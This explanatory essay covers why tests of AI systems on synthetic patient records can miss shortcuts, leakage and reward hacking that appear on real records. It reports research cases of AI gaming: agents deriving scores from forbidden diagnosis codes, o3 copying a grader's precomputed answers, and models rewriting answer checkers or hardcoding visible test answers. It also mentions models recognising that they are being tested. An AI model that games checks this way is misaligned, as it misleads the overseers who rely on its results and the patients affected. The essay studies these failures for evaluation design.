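# Why misaligned behaviour may appear only when systems built on synthetic data meet real records

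## Specification gaming, shortcuts and synthetic records

Developers often run early tests of AI systems that work with medical records on synthetic records, which describe no real patients, because real records are private and hard to obtain. A system can pass those tests and then misbehave on real records, with no change to its design, because the real records contain opportunities for specification gaming or shortcuts that the synthetic ones lacked.

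Suppose a hospital wants a model that estimates, at admission, how likely each patient is to die during the stay. The developers test it on several thousand invented patients, whose records hold only what a doctor would know on arrival, and find nothing wrong. They then fit the same model to the hospital's own database, and its accuracy jumps because it can use diagnosis codes that reflect how each stay ended. A patient who came in with stomach pain and died of septic shock has "septic shock" on file, though nobody knew that at admission. The model is therefore of little use for new patients, whose codes do not exist yet.

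The hospital is imaginary, but real diagnostic codes work this way. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* that American hospitals finalise them only after discharge. The codes also usually lack timestamps, according to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, so the table itself doesn't show that they were finalised late.

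### What went wrong at the hospital

Misaligned behaviour departs from what designers or users intended. The hospital's model fits this definition because its users wanted a forecast, but it reported what was in the discharge paperwork instead.

Statisticians call this fault in the data "leakage". The model uses information that would not exist when it has to give its answer, or that was derived from the answer itself. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, use the word more broadly. They count 294 affected papers across 17 fields and sort the errors into eight types, several of which involve researchers letting test data slip into training. The hospital's problem falls under their category of features that are not legitimate. Their example is a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took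 blood-pressure drugs. They argue that judging legitimacy requires knowledge of the domain and depends on the task. A diabetes code from last year's admission is usually fair evidence, unlike one from the current stay.

A leak is one kind of shortcut. A shortcut is any feature or action that raises the score on the data at hand without doing the intended task, and shortcut learning is the process by which a model comes to depend on one. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always top right or bottom left, and the moons top left or bottom right. The network relied on position, and its performance fell to guessing when the experimenters moved the objects. This shortcut was not a leak, because position was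 available at prediction time, but using it did not amount to recognising a star. Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019), in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, mention a similar shortcut in medicine, where a classifier was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph had a ruler in it.

Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcut opportunities, which are in the data, from the way a model combines features into a rule. A test on records without a shortcut opportunity doesn't measure the model's tendency to take it.

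The hospital also made a mistake by telling the developers to maximise a score on past admissions without saying that the inputs had to exist at admission. This is objective misspecification, where the stated objective rewards the unwanted behaviour and no instruction forbids it.

Suppose the hospital replaces the model with an agent, a language model that writes and runs its own analysis code, and adds a rule against using diagnosis codes from the current stay. The agent computes a "severity score" from those same codes and uses the score in its prediction, which roughly follows the wording of the rule but defeats its purpose. This is specification gaming, which many sources call reward hacking. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and they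 had collected around 60 examples. In one, designers wanted a robot arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over.

Their definition also covers the hospital's original mistake, since they attribute such behaviour to a misspecified task and not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that build clinical risk models, distinguishes two cases within that definition. An agent that picks a leaking field when nobody has mentioned timing shows objective misspecification. Picking the same field after an explicit instruction to predict at admission is closer to specification gaming. The distinction matters for the remedy, because adding such an instruction may fix a misspecified objective, but an agent that games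 its instructions has already received it.

Krakovna and colleagues also describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a bug in the simulator. They think similar failures can happen in real settings, because the underlying fault is a false assumption about the world, often about a detail that never occurred to the designer. Whoever wrote the hospital's invented patients made the false assumption that the database would hold, for each admission, only what people knew at admission.

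An affordance is something the environment lets a system do, such as read a field, call a tool or edit a file. The readable column of discharge codes was an affordance that the synthetic records did not have. It became a shortcut only because reading it raised the score; a readable column of allergies would have been harmless. Agents usually have many more affordances than a risk model does. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) includes a scale for rating affordances in simulated scenarios, from 1 for a purely advisory conversation to 10 for broad and direct powers to act. The rating includes writable tools, permissions, communication channels and access to sensitive information, whether or not the model under test uses them. Krakovna and colleagues point out that in the real world the objective itself is stored somewhere, perhaps as a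 file on a computer, and an agent may be able to change it. A sealed simulator removes that affordance.

A system can do all this without any intent. Ramadan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, using only the codes from the same admission. Given one patient who died in hospital and one who did not, it assigned the higher risk to the patient who died 97.6% of the time, and two more elaborate methods did no better. Bao and colleagues ran a deterministic program that contains no language model and adds whichever variable most improves the score, and it also selected the leaking fields. They use the term reward hacking "without attributing intent", and "misaligned" does not imply intent here either.

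Rats in a maze seemed to tell subtle colours apart, which was surprising given their eyesight, until researchers found that the animals were smelling the paint. Geirhos and colleagues, who recount this story, advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning adequately explains the result. It seems sensible to apply their advice to scheming too.

### Kinds of synthetic record

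A synthetic record comes from rules, a generative model or an author, and does not describe a real patient. Its source affects which shortcuts it can contain.

Synthea, an open-source program, is the usual example of a rule-based simulator. *Synthea Synthetic Data Overview*, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, explains that the program generates a population from US Census figures and simulates each person from birth until death or the present day. Every person passes through a set of disease modules, which work like flow charts. A "delay" lets time pass, a "guard" holds the person until a criterion is met, and clinical states add entries such as a medical condition or a procedure to the record. At each branch, the program follows a logical rule or picks a path by weighted chance. Module authors work from published incidence and prevalence statistics and from care guidelines,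 never from an individual's data. A correlation therefore appears in Synthea records only if somebody wrote it into the rules or it follows from the rules they wrote.

Other generators learn from real records. Pilgram and El Emam (2025), in *Practical Applications of Synthetic Data Generation*, describe models that estimate how all the variables in a real dataset vary together and then draw new records from that pattern. Some use sequences of decision trees, and others are generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces records while a second tries to tell them from real ones. The synthetic data can closely match the original. For example, a mortality model scored an AUROC (explained below) of 0.940 with synthetic versions of 90,514 COVID-19 cases from Ontario and 0.945 with the real cases, and age and date were the strongest predictors in both. But a generator this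 accurate can also copy a leak. If discharge codes in the source data reveal which patients died, the synthetic codes may reveal it too, so synthetic data is not always free of shortcuts.

Pilgram and El Emam also call a table "partially synthetic" if only some of its columns are artificial, and a dataset "hybrid" if it mixes real and invented records. Both kinds still contain information about real people.

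Clinicians have long written vignettes, or short cases, for teaching and examinations, and language models now produce them in bulk, along with other clinical text. *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* covers applications from stroke notes to radiology reports. An author tends to include what is relevant to the case, and leftover billing and administrative text rarely is.

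Agents need tools to act with as well as data to read, so testers build simulated environments, such as a mock records system with invented patients, a search function, a message channel and a form for ordering drugs. The testers invent the actions available to the agent as well as the data. If they build no way to overwrite a laboratory result, no test run will show an agent overwriting one.

De-identified records differ from synthetic ones, and MITRE warns against confusing the two. For finding shortcuts, de-identified records count as real. MIMIC-IV, a research database on which much of this field depends, holds records of real admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, with names removed and dates shifted. Its diagnosis codes and lengths of stay come from real care, so the leaks are still there, and Ramadan and colleagues got their result from this database. Careful builders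 miss these leaks too. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) corrects an earlier version of its own death-prediction model, whose inputs had included the total length of stay in intensive care, which nobody knows until the patient leaves.

Developers still have good reasons to begin with invented patients. Privacy is the most common reason in health care, according to Pilgram and El Emam, and *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research* notes that synthetic data help organisations comply with the main American and European privacy laws, HIPAA and the GDPR. Removing names from real records does not guarantee privacy. In 1997, according to MITRE, Latanya Sweeney picked out the record of the governor of Massachusetts from data without identifiers. A fitted generator can also memorise real patients,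 so its output needs its own privacy check. Synthetic data are also easier to obtain. Researchers need credentials and a signed agreement to use MIMIC-IV, while anybody can run Synthea for free. Generators can supply extra records where a dataset is small or a group of patients is under-represented, and a wrong drug order in a simulated ward harms nobody. As of 2025, however, synthetic data could not stand alone as evidence for regulatory approval. Regulators had no harmonised criteria for accepting synthetic patients, and findings from them still needed confirmation on real data.

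### AUROC and AUPRC

Studies of clinical prediction mostly report two scores, both of which depend only on how a model ranks patients by risk.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is based on precision, the share of patients flagged by the model who really have the outcome. Analysts often approximate AUPRC by average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each true case in the ranking. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) notes that random guessing gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the prevalence, the share of all patients who have the outcome.

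Suppose two of 100 admissions end in death, which gives 2 × 98 = 196 pairs of one death and one survivor. A model using only admission data ranks all 100 patients by risk of death and places the two who die at 5th and 10th. Adding the discharge codes moves them up to 1st and 4th.

| | Admission data only | With discharge codes |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors ranked above each death | 4 and 8 | 0 and 2 |
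| Pairs in the right order | 184 of 196 | 194 of 196 |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Precision at each death | 1/5 and 2/10 | 1/1 and 2/4 |
| AUPRC (average precision) | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The leak raises AUROC by 0.05 and AUPRC by 0.55. Bao and colleagues found a similar difference on MIMIC-IV, where leaking fields raised AUROC by 0.07 and AUPRC by 0.38. Someone who tracked only AUROC could mistake the leak for a modest improvement.

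McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show where the difference comes from:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big]$$

$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - P(y=0)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

Here *t* runs over the scores of the patients who had the outcome, FPR(*t*) is the share of the other patients who score above *t*, and *P*(*y* = 0) is the proportion of patients without the outcome. AUPRC divides each false positive rate by the share of all patients above that score. This share is tiny near the top of the ranking, so wrongly placing a patient without the outcome there lowers AUPRC a lot. Correcting the order of two neighbouring patients raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more the higher the pair is ranked.

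Specialists disagree about which score suits rare outcomes. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, favours AUPRC on the ground that many easy true negatives can make AUROC misleadingly high. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, see no reason to call AUROC misleading and object that AUPRC has no clear interpretation. McDermott and colleagues also deny that AUPRC is generally better for rare outcomes, and add that it can favour improvements in patient groups where the outcome is common.

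This dispute matters less for finding leaks. AUPRC often makes the jump easier to see, but neither score shows whether the jump comes from a leak or a real gain in skill. To find out, somebody has to check when each field was created. AUPRC values from different datasets also have to be compared carefully, because AUPRC changes with prevalence. A value of 0.20 is ten times what random guessing would score where 2% of patients die, but worse than guessing where 30% die.

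## Why a test cannot reveal a shortcut that its data lack

The hospital's developers found nothing wrong when they tested their model on invented patients because those patients had no discharge codes. A system can take a shortcut only if the shortcut is present, the system can reach it, taking it raises the score, and the system finds it. A test that removes any one of these conditions will detect no shortcut, and testers cannot learn from that result whether the other three hold.

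All four conditions held when the developers fitted the model to the real database. The database contained the codes, the model could read the column, the codes improved its score, and the fitting procedure picked them up. If any one had failed, the test would not have revealed the shortcut. The developers could have left out the codes, as they did with the invented patients, or hidden the column from the model. They could also have asked for a forecast that the codes don't help with, such as the weekday of discharge, or supplied too few patients for the fitting procedure to pick up the pattern.

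Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, build this dependence on the environment into a formal definition. They compare a proxy, the reward that the designers wrote down, with the true reward, which reflects what they wanted. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and *J*(π) is the total reward it can expect. The two rewards are "hackable", relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

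$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, bedroom and kitchen but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2, while cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both, so the proxy is hackable. If the robot is tested in a house that has only an attic, it can either clean the attic or not, and both rewards favour cleaning. The proxy is as faulty as before, but nothing the robot does in that house can reveal the fault.

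Skalse and colleagues also prove that if the set includes every policy, even those that act partly at random, two rewards are unhackable only if one is constant or both rank all policies alike. Two rewards count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, whether or not training would ever reach those policies. So the theorem doesn't show that a system will game its reward, but it does mean that finding no gaming within a narrow set of possible actions is weak evidence about a wider set.

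### A column can survive while its shortcut disappears

A missing column is fairly easy to notice. A synthetic dataset can also contain the right column and still lack the shortcut.

Suppose a model has to detect sepsis among 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have it. Doctors ordered a blood culture for 80% of the patients with sepsis and 5% of the others. They ordered it when they suspected sepsis, so a model that relies on the order mostly reproduces their suspicion. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a similar marker in skin images, the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous.

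In the real records, 1,250 patients (12.5%) have an order, 800 with sepsis and 450 without. A patient with an order therefore has a 64% chance of sepsis, compared with 10% for patients overall. A hypothetical generator copies each column's overall frequency but draws the columns independently.

| | Real records | Columns drawn independently |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a culture order | 1,250 (12.5%) | 1,250 (12.5%) |
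| Of these, patients with sepsis | 800 | 125 |
| Chance of sepsis with an order | 64% | 10% |
| Chance of sepsis without an order | 2.3% | 10% |
| AUROC from the order alone | 0.875 | 0.5 |

A quality check that compares the two datasets one column at a time will pass, because 12.5% of patients have a culture order and 10% have sepsis in both. But in the synthetic records, culture orders carry no information about sepsis, so a model fitted to those records will learn to ignore the orders instead of using them as a shortcut. Comparing pairs of columns would reveal this difference between the datasets.

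Other generators would keep the link to different degrees. A sequence of decision trees or a generative adversarial network should keep most of it if it fits the data well and sepsis is among the columns. A generator that draws culture orders from age and sex alone keeps only as much of the link as age and sex explain. In Synthea, the link would be as strong as its rules make it. A language model writing patient cases would probably pair cultures with sepsis, as textbooks do, but its rates could differ from 80% and 5%. A partially synthetic table keeps the link intact if both columns are real.

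Testers who have data both with and without a shortcut can make use of the difference. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven AI agents synthetic tables and told them to make the most accurate predictions they could. In one task, many rows share a source, which they call an entity. A clinical equivalent would be a patient with several admissions. The number to predict is

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

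A model can legitimately learn the part of the target that depends on the features *x*, but not the offset *b*<sub>e</sub>, which is random for each entity. But the public test set has the same entities as the training data, so an agent can look up an entity's past values and copy its offset. This doesn't work on the hidden test set, which contains only new entities. Language-model judges classed 82.5% of runs on this task as reward hacking, compared with 16.3% on a task whose labels were coin flips, where an agent could gain only by fitting the public labels, and 57.1% over all three tasks. The tables described no real people, but they exposed a lot of reward hacking because the testers had planted shortcuts in them.

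### How many cases a test needs

A test can contain a shortcut and still miss the behaviour if the shortcut is rare. Let *q* be the share of test cases that offer the shortcut, meaning that it is present, reachable and rewarded, and let *r* be the rate at which the system then finds and takes it. A single case shows the behaviour with probability *qr*. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* cases is

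$$1-(1-qr)^n$$

If 2% of cases contain a shortcut (*q* = 0.02) and the system takes it half the time (*r* = 0.5), the chance of seeing it do so at least once in 300 cases is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only one case in a thousand contains the shortcut, the chance falls to 14%, and the testers would need about 6,000 cases to get back to 95%.

If *q* is zero, the chance of the test revealing the shortcut is zero at any *n*, and adding more patients from the same generator does not help. A clean result is then certain whether the system would take the shortcut every time or never, so it should not change anyone's estimate of *r*.

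The formula holds only if testers recognise the behaviour whenever it occurs. If they catch only a fraction *d* of it, *qr* becomes *qrd*. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a 2025 post by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives some idea of *d*. METR searched one set of runs both by looking for suspiciously high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. It found five cases of gaming in total, but only two by both methods.

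The independence of synthetic records is also doubtful. Three hundred patients written from one template, with different names and ages, may provide little more evidence than a single case. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, recommends that reports of reward hacking state the number of independent runs and what opportunity the system had to inspect the tests or scoring code. These correspond roughly to *n* and *q*, and a report of zero incidents is hard to interpret without them.

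### How misbehaviour can begin after a clean test

A model that behaves well in a test on synthetic records may still misbehave on real ones for any of three reasons. It may learn the shortcut when developers retrain it on real records. It may be frozen but already have a disposition that the test gave it no chance to show. Or, if it is an agent, it may find a shortcut by searching while in use.

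At the hospital, the model was retrained after it passed its test. Retraining kept the design but changed the weights, so strictly speaking the developers had not tested the model that misbehaved. They could have avoided the surprise by testing the retrained model on patients who did not have codes yet.

A frozen model has the same weights on real records as it had in the test, but its test score does not establish what those weights do on other data. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that all score about equally well on held-out data from the same source. Suppose no synthetic patient ever has a blood culture order, so the column for it is always zero. Training adjusts a neural network's random starting weights, but it never corrects the ones attached to this column, so they keep their starting values unless the developers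 add a penalty that shrinks unused weights. Two networks trained this way can make identical predictions for every synthetic patient but different predictions for a real patient who has an order.

D'Amour and colleagues measured something similar with the real records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury, using three types of network with five random seeds each (a seed fixes the starting weights). All 15 did about equally well on the ordinary test, scoring between 34.59 and 36.61 on a version of AUPRC adjusted for prevalence.

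Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury from the level of creatinine in the blood. Most patients have it measured in a routine morning panel, while those who need closer watching often have extra tests at other times, in a smaller panel. The time and choice of tests are therefore clues to a patient's risk, whatever the results. D'Amour and colleagues shifted every patient's timeline by a fixed number of hours and removed the blood tests that have no direct bearing on the diagnosis. The models' scores fell and varied more from one model to another. Of two networks that differed only in their random seed, one changed its risk estimates far more than the other, and the decisions that flipped were mostly different in each. A model trained without timestamps scored as well as the others on the ordinary test, so the training data did not require the models to rely on the time of day.

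The changes to the records were an imperfect probe, as D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge, because kidney function does vary over the day and the removed tests contain some real information. But this would not explain why near-identical models reacted so differently. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from the more familiar problem in which the shortcut predicts better than legitimate information on the training data, as the discharge codes did, so any competent fitting procedure will use it. When a pipeline is underspecified, the ordinary test score cannot separate a model that relies on the shortcut from one that doesn't, and which one the developers get may depend on the random seed.

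A language model may also bring a disposition from its earlier training. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, traced one such disposition to synthetic training data. In their arithmetic puzzle, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target number. It can edit both the file containing the puzzle and the program that checks the answer. An honest model writes a correct expression, but a model can also pass by changing the target or rewriting the checker to accept anything.

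The researchers had a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, produce worked examples and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2% of these passed by cheating, and the filter could not remove them because passing was its only criterion. The researchers then trained other models to imitate the examples, and afterwards used reinforcement learning to reward them for passing. Almost none of them cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but by the end two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, cheated in over 96% of cases. Neither learned to cheat from the same reinforcement learning without the examples. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its cheating stayed near zero throughout.

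The effect varied among the eight models. Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated even after seeing the examples, some smaller models stayed below 20%, and two models learned to cheat without any examples. The main experiment also did not test a frozen model, because reinforcement learning kept changing the weights. In a follow-up that came closer, Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, a standard benchmark, with some of the tests visible and others hidden. Among Qwen3-8B's solutions that passed the visible tests, 3% gamed them after the imitation stage and 17% after reinforcement learning on the puzzles. The corresponding rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it. These rates are approximate, because another language model classified the solutions and its agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial.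 Imitation had taught the models to override the checker on the puzzles, but on HumanEval they cheated by writing the answers to visible tests directly into their code.

A test whose data lacked the shortcut would have revealed nothing wrong with any of these models. The same clean result can also occur because a frozen model recognises that it is being tested.

An agent can also find shortcuts as it explores its surroundings during a task. *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 agent runs (69%). The agents typically did some legitimate work before they exploited anything, so neither a scan of the environment at the start nor a check of the final answer would catch the exploit. The agents that picked leaking clinical fields in *LeakBench* also found them while carrying out a task.

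How many loopholes an agent finds depends on how well it searches. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 real regulations, removed the amendments that had later closed loopholes, and had a language model devise high-scoring strategies under the original rules. With the same budget of attempts, the model rediscovered 43% of the loopholes through repeated prompting and 61% when reinforcement learning updated its weights during the search.

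A test can therefore find no cheating because the model lacks the skill to cheat. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) includes a data-entry task in which one assignment's file is empty and the agent can invent an answer that passes the format check. Some models without reasoning training struggled to get far enough in such tasks to cheat. In four pairs of open models, the version with more reasoning training gamed the paper's tasks 32% to 170% more often than its partner. Developers who test a weaker model and then upgrade it may find that the new model exploits a shortcut they had judged harmless.

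### Gaming rates depend on the environment

A low rate of gaming in one environment does not carry over to another, even for the same model. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step data and programming tasks. One task was to search a 50-megabyte log for certain entries, which took about eight tool calls to do honestly. In one run, OpenAI's o3 listed the contents of the task folder, found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader, and copied them out in two calls. Across all tasks, gaming rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

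Thaman then hardened the environment by restricting file access, verifying each step, randomising intermediate results and tightening the checks on output. The average rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative drop of 87.7%, while the share of tasks completed barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. With the grader's file out of reach, o3 did the log task honestly. Since the models were the same in both conditions, the improvement came from removing opportunities. The designers of an invented records system may harden it by accident if they don't think to include leftover exports, grading files or write permissions. Testers who see a similarly low rate there could easily credit the model rather than the missing opportunities.

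Thaman also made the honest work harder without changing the openings for gaming, by adding data and decoys and tightening the limits on time and memory. The median number of tool calls in successful honest runs rose from 12 to 23, and gaming increased in all 13 models.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
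| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The samples were small, and the increases for the two Claude models could be chance on their own, but increases in all 13 models are unlikely to be. Thaman attributes the pattern to models taking an exploit when it is simpler than the honest solution. If that is right, real records could increase gaming without adding any new exploits, just by being messier and slower to work through than synthetic ones.

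METR had reported a larger contrast in 2025. It found that o3 gamed 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a suite of mostly software tasks, and did so more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a suite of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually gamed the scoring in every run. METR suggested that the difference between the suites might be because o3 could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, because the tasks were harder, or because the scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools) was different. Some of the gap may also come from detection, because METR staff read every run in three RE-Bench task families but relied on another model to flag suspicious runs on HCAST.

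*EvalSafetyGap* seems right to warn against pooling gaming rates from different studies, because so many things vary at once. Thaman's comparisons are more informative than METR's here because they change the environment and keep the models fixed.

### Exploits that exist only in a simulator, or only outside one

Synthetic environments also contain loopholes that the real world lacks, and these can make a system look worse in testing than it would be in use. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, some of which depend on flaws in a simulator. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulator let them push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. In another case, a controller trained inside a neural network's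 imitation of the video game Doom learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming. This trick relied on errors in the imitation and would fail in the real game.

If a system exploits a shortcut in a test, that is evidence that it will exploit a shortcut when it has one, but not that the real environment has the same shortcut. If a mock hospital system accepts drug orders with no dose, and an agent learns to submit them to finish faster, the testers need to check whether the real system would accept such orders before they draw conclusions about what would happen on the ward.

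The best-known exploit in the other direction appears in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), in which Bird and Layzell describe running an evolutionary algorithm, a program that tries out many designs and breeds new ones from the best, on real circuits. The goal was an oscillator that produced a steady 25 kHz signal using ten transistors and none of the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. Random circuits almost never oscillate, so Layzell got the search started by also rewarding strong output, even if it was only noise. Half of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. But some circuits scored highly without oscillating stably. They used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up radio signals from nearby computers, then amplified them. These signals were steady enough to score well over the two-thousandths of a second that the equipment sampled.

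Bird and Layzell argue that this could not in practice have happened in a simulation. The designer of a simulation has to specify in advance what can affect the circuit, and includes only what seems relevant. Nobody designing an oscillator would have thought to simulate the computers across the room. Some of the successful oscillators also stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. When the researchers simulated evolved oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real hardware, the simulated versions did not oscillate.

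In an earlier experiment, Layzell's circuits failed whenever he disconnected the oscilloscope he was using to observe them, because they had come to use it as a path to ground. The simulator could reproduce this dependency once the simulated circuit included a resistor to represent the oscilloscope, but someone had to find the dependency in the laboratory first to know what to add.

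## What synthetic patient records leave out

Real patient records contain traces of how staff worked, which synthetic records often leave out. Suppose a woman with pneumonia arrives at the hospital at two on a Sunday morning. A worried nurse orders a lactate test, which helps to detect sepsis, and nobody checks the patient's cholesterol. The doctor copies last year's admission note, which calls her a smoker, while the nurse's form says she quit. After she goes home, a coder picks whichever of two acceptable codes for her pneumonia pays the hospital more. All of this ends up in her record, and a model could use the hour, the lactate order and the empty cholesterol field to guess how ill she looked to the staff, without reading any test results.

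### How a simulator and a generator each make a patient

A rule-based simulator starts with the patient's condition and derives the record from it. For *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) built a small one to study how training changes the questions a language-model agent asks. For an emergency case, the program first draws a hidden severity (none, moderate or high). It then gives each of 18 clinical findings a yes or a no, using fixed probabilities. The agent requests findings one at a time before committing to an action. Murphy and Saenz set the value of each action for each severity by hand, and the agent's score is that value minus 0.03 points for each finding it requested.

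In this simulator, every finding has a value before anyone asks for it, whereas in a hospital a lactate result exists only if somebody ordered the test. Murphy and Saenz acknowledge that their cases lack the noise, missing data and demographic complexity of clinical records, as well as documentation errors, ambiguous symptoms, conflicting records, patient preferences and disagreement among clinicians. They left these out on purpose to keep the simulator simple enough to calculate the best possible sequence of questions. They do not offer it as evidence of clinical safety. Such a list helps anyone who wants to reuse a simulator, though it can include only the omissions its developers noticed.

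A fitted generator starts with real records, but its developers usually discard much of the records' content before training. *High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million-Patient Diabetes Cohort* (Ortuño, de la Oliva Roque and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 908,673 adults with diabetes from the public health system of Andalusia, in Spain. The researchers reduced each patient to a sex and an ordered series of visits, and each visit to the patient's age and any diagnoses from a list of about 80 conditions besides diabetes. They also dropped conditions without an accurate visit date. The record of the woman with pneumonia would show a female patient of a certain age with at most one new diagnosis, and would omit the lactate test, the hour, both versions of her smoking history and the bill.

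Ortuño and colleagues' generator is a neural network that learns to compress each patient history into a short list of numbers and rebuild it. Adversarial training makes the output more realistic. The training method also limits the influence of any single patient, which protects privacy but makes rare combinations harder to learn. The researchers then generated 800,000 new histories per run and discarded about 12% of the synthetic patients, mostly because they lacked a diabetes diagnosis or a recorded sex. They also filled in missing ages from neighbouring visits and kept only the first entry of each chronic disease. These steps are reasonable for studying how diabetes progresses. But repeated entries for the same disease may show how closely staff were watching a patient, and keeping only the first entry removes that information.

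Other developers simplify the diagnosis codes. *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS* (the EHDS is the European Union's framework for sharing health data) includes a generator for about 181,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, whose developers first converted the codes to broader groups called phecodes. If the two pneumonia codes belong to one group, the coder's choice between them disappears. Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025), in *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, recommend similar preparation for medical AI in general, such as removing implausible laboratory values, filling gaps and harmonising codes. This preparation is sound for building a medical model, but it also removes the traces that a test for shortcuts needs.

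| Trace in the real record | Rule-based simulator | Fitted generator |
|---|---|---|
| A code that staff file after discharge | Appears with the event, unless a rule delays it | Loses its filing time if the developers keep only visits or ages |
| A test order that reflects suspicion | Present only if a rule ties orders to suspicion | Can survive if orders have their own column |
| An empty field for a test nobody ordered | Often filled, or empty at random | Can survive if "missing" counts as a value, but not if the developers fill the gaps |
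| Copied or contradictory notes | Absent unless somebody writes them in | Absent if the developers use only coded tables |
| A code that reflects local habit or payment | Usually one standard code per condition | Blurred or lost when the developers merge codes |
| A rare combination of conditions | Present only if the rules allow it | Learned from few examples, so often wrong |

### How developers judge synthetic records

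Developers usually check synthetic data by comparing its distributions with those of real data, and by training a model on synthetic records and testing it on real ones. *Synthetic but Not Realistic* (Kuo, Gallego and Jorm, 2026) cites a systematic review in which over 80% of studies relied mainly on these two kinds of check.

For a column of categories, such as diagnoses, a distribution check can add up the differences in frequency between the two datasets and halve the total, so that 0 means identical columns. Other checks compare every pair of columns. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, give the general form. If *S* is the real dataset, S̃ the synthetic one and *f* an analysis, such as the share of patients who are men over 60, the developers choose some analyses and measure

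$$|f(S) - f(\tilde{S})|$$

for each. A small difference is good evidence about the analyses they chose, but usually not about any others. Mathematicians can sometimes extend the guarantee, for instance from simple tables to the error of a logistic regression, but this is hard for more complex analyses.

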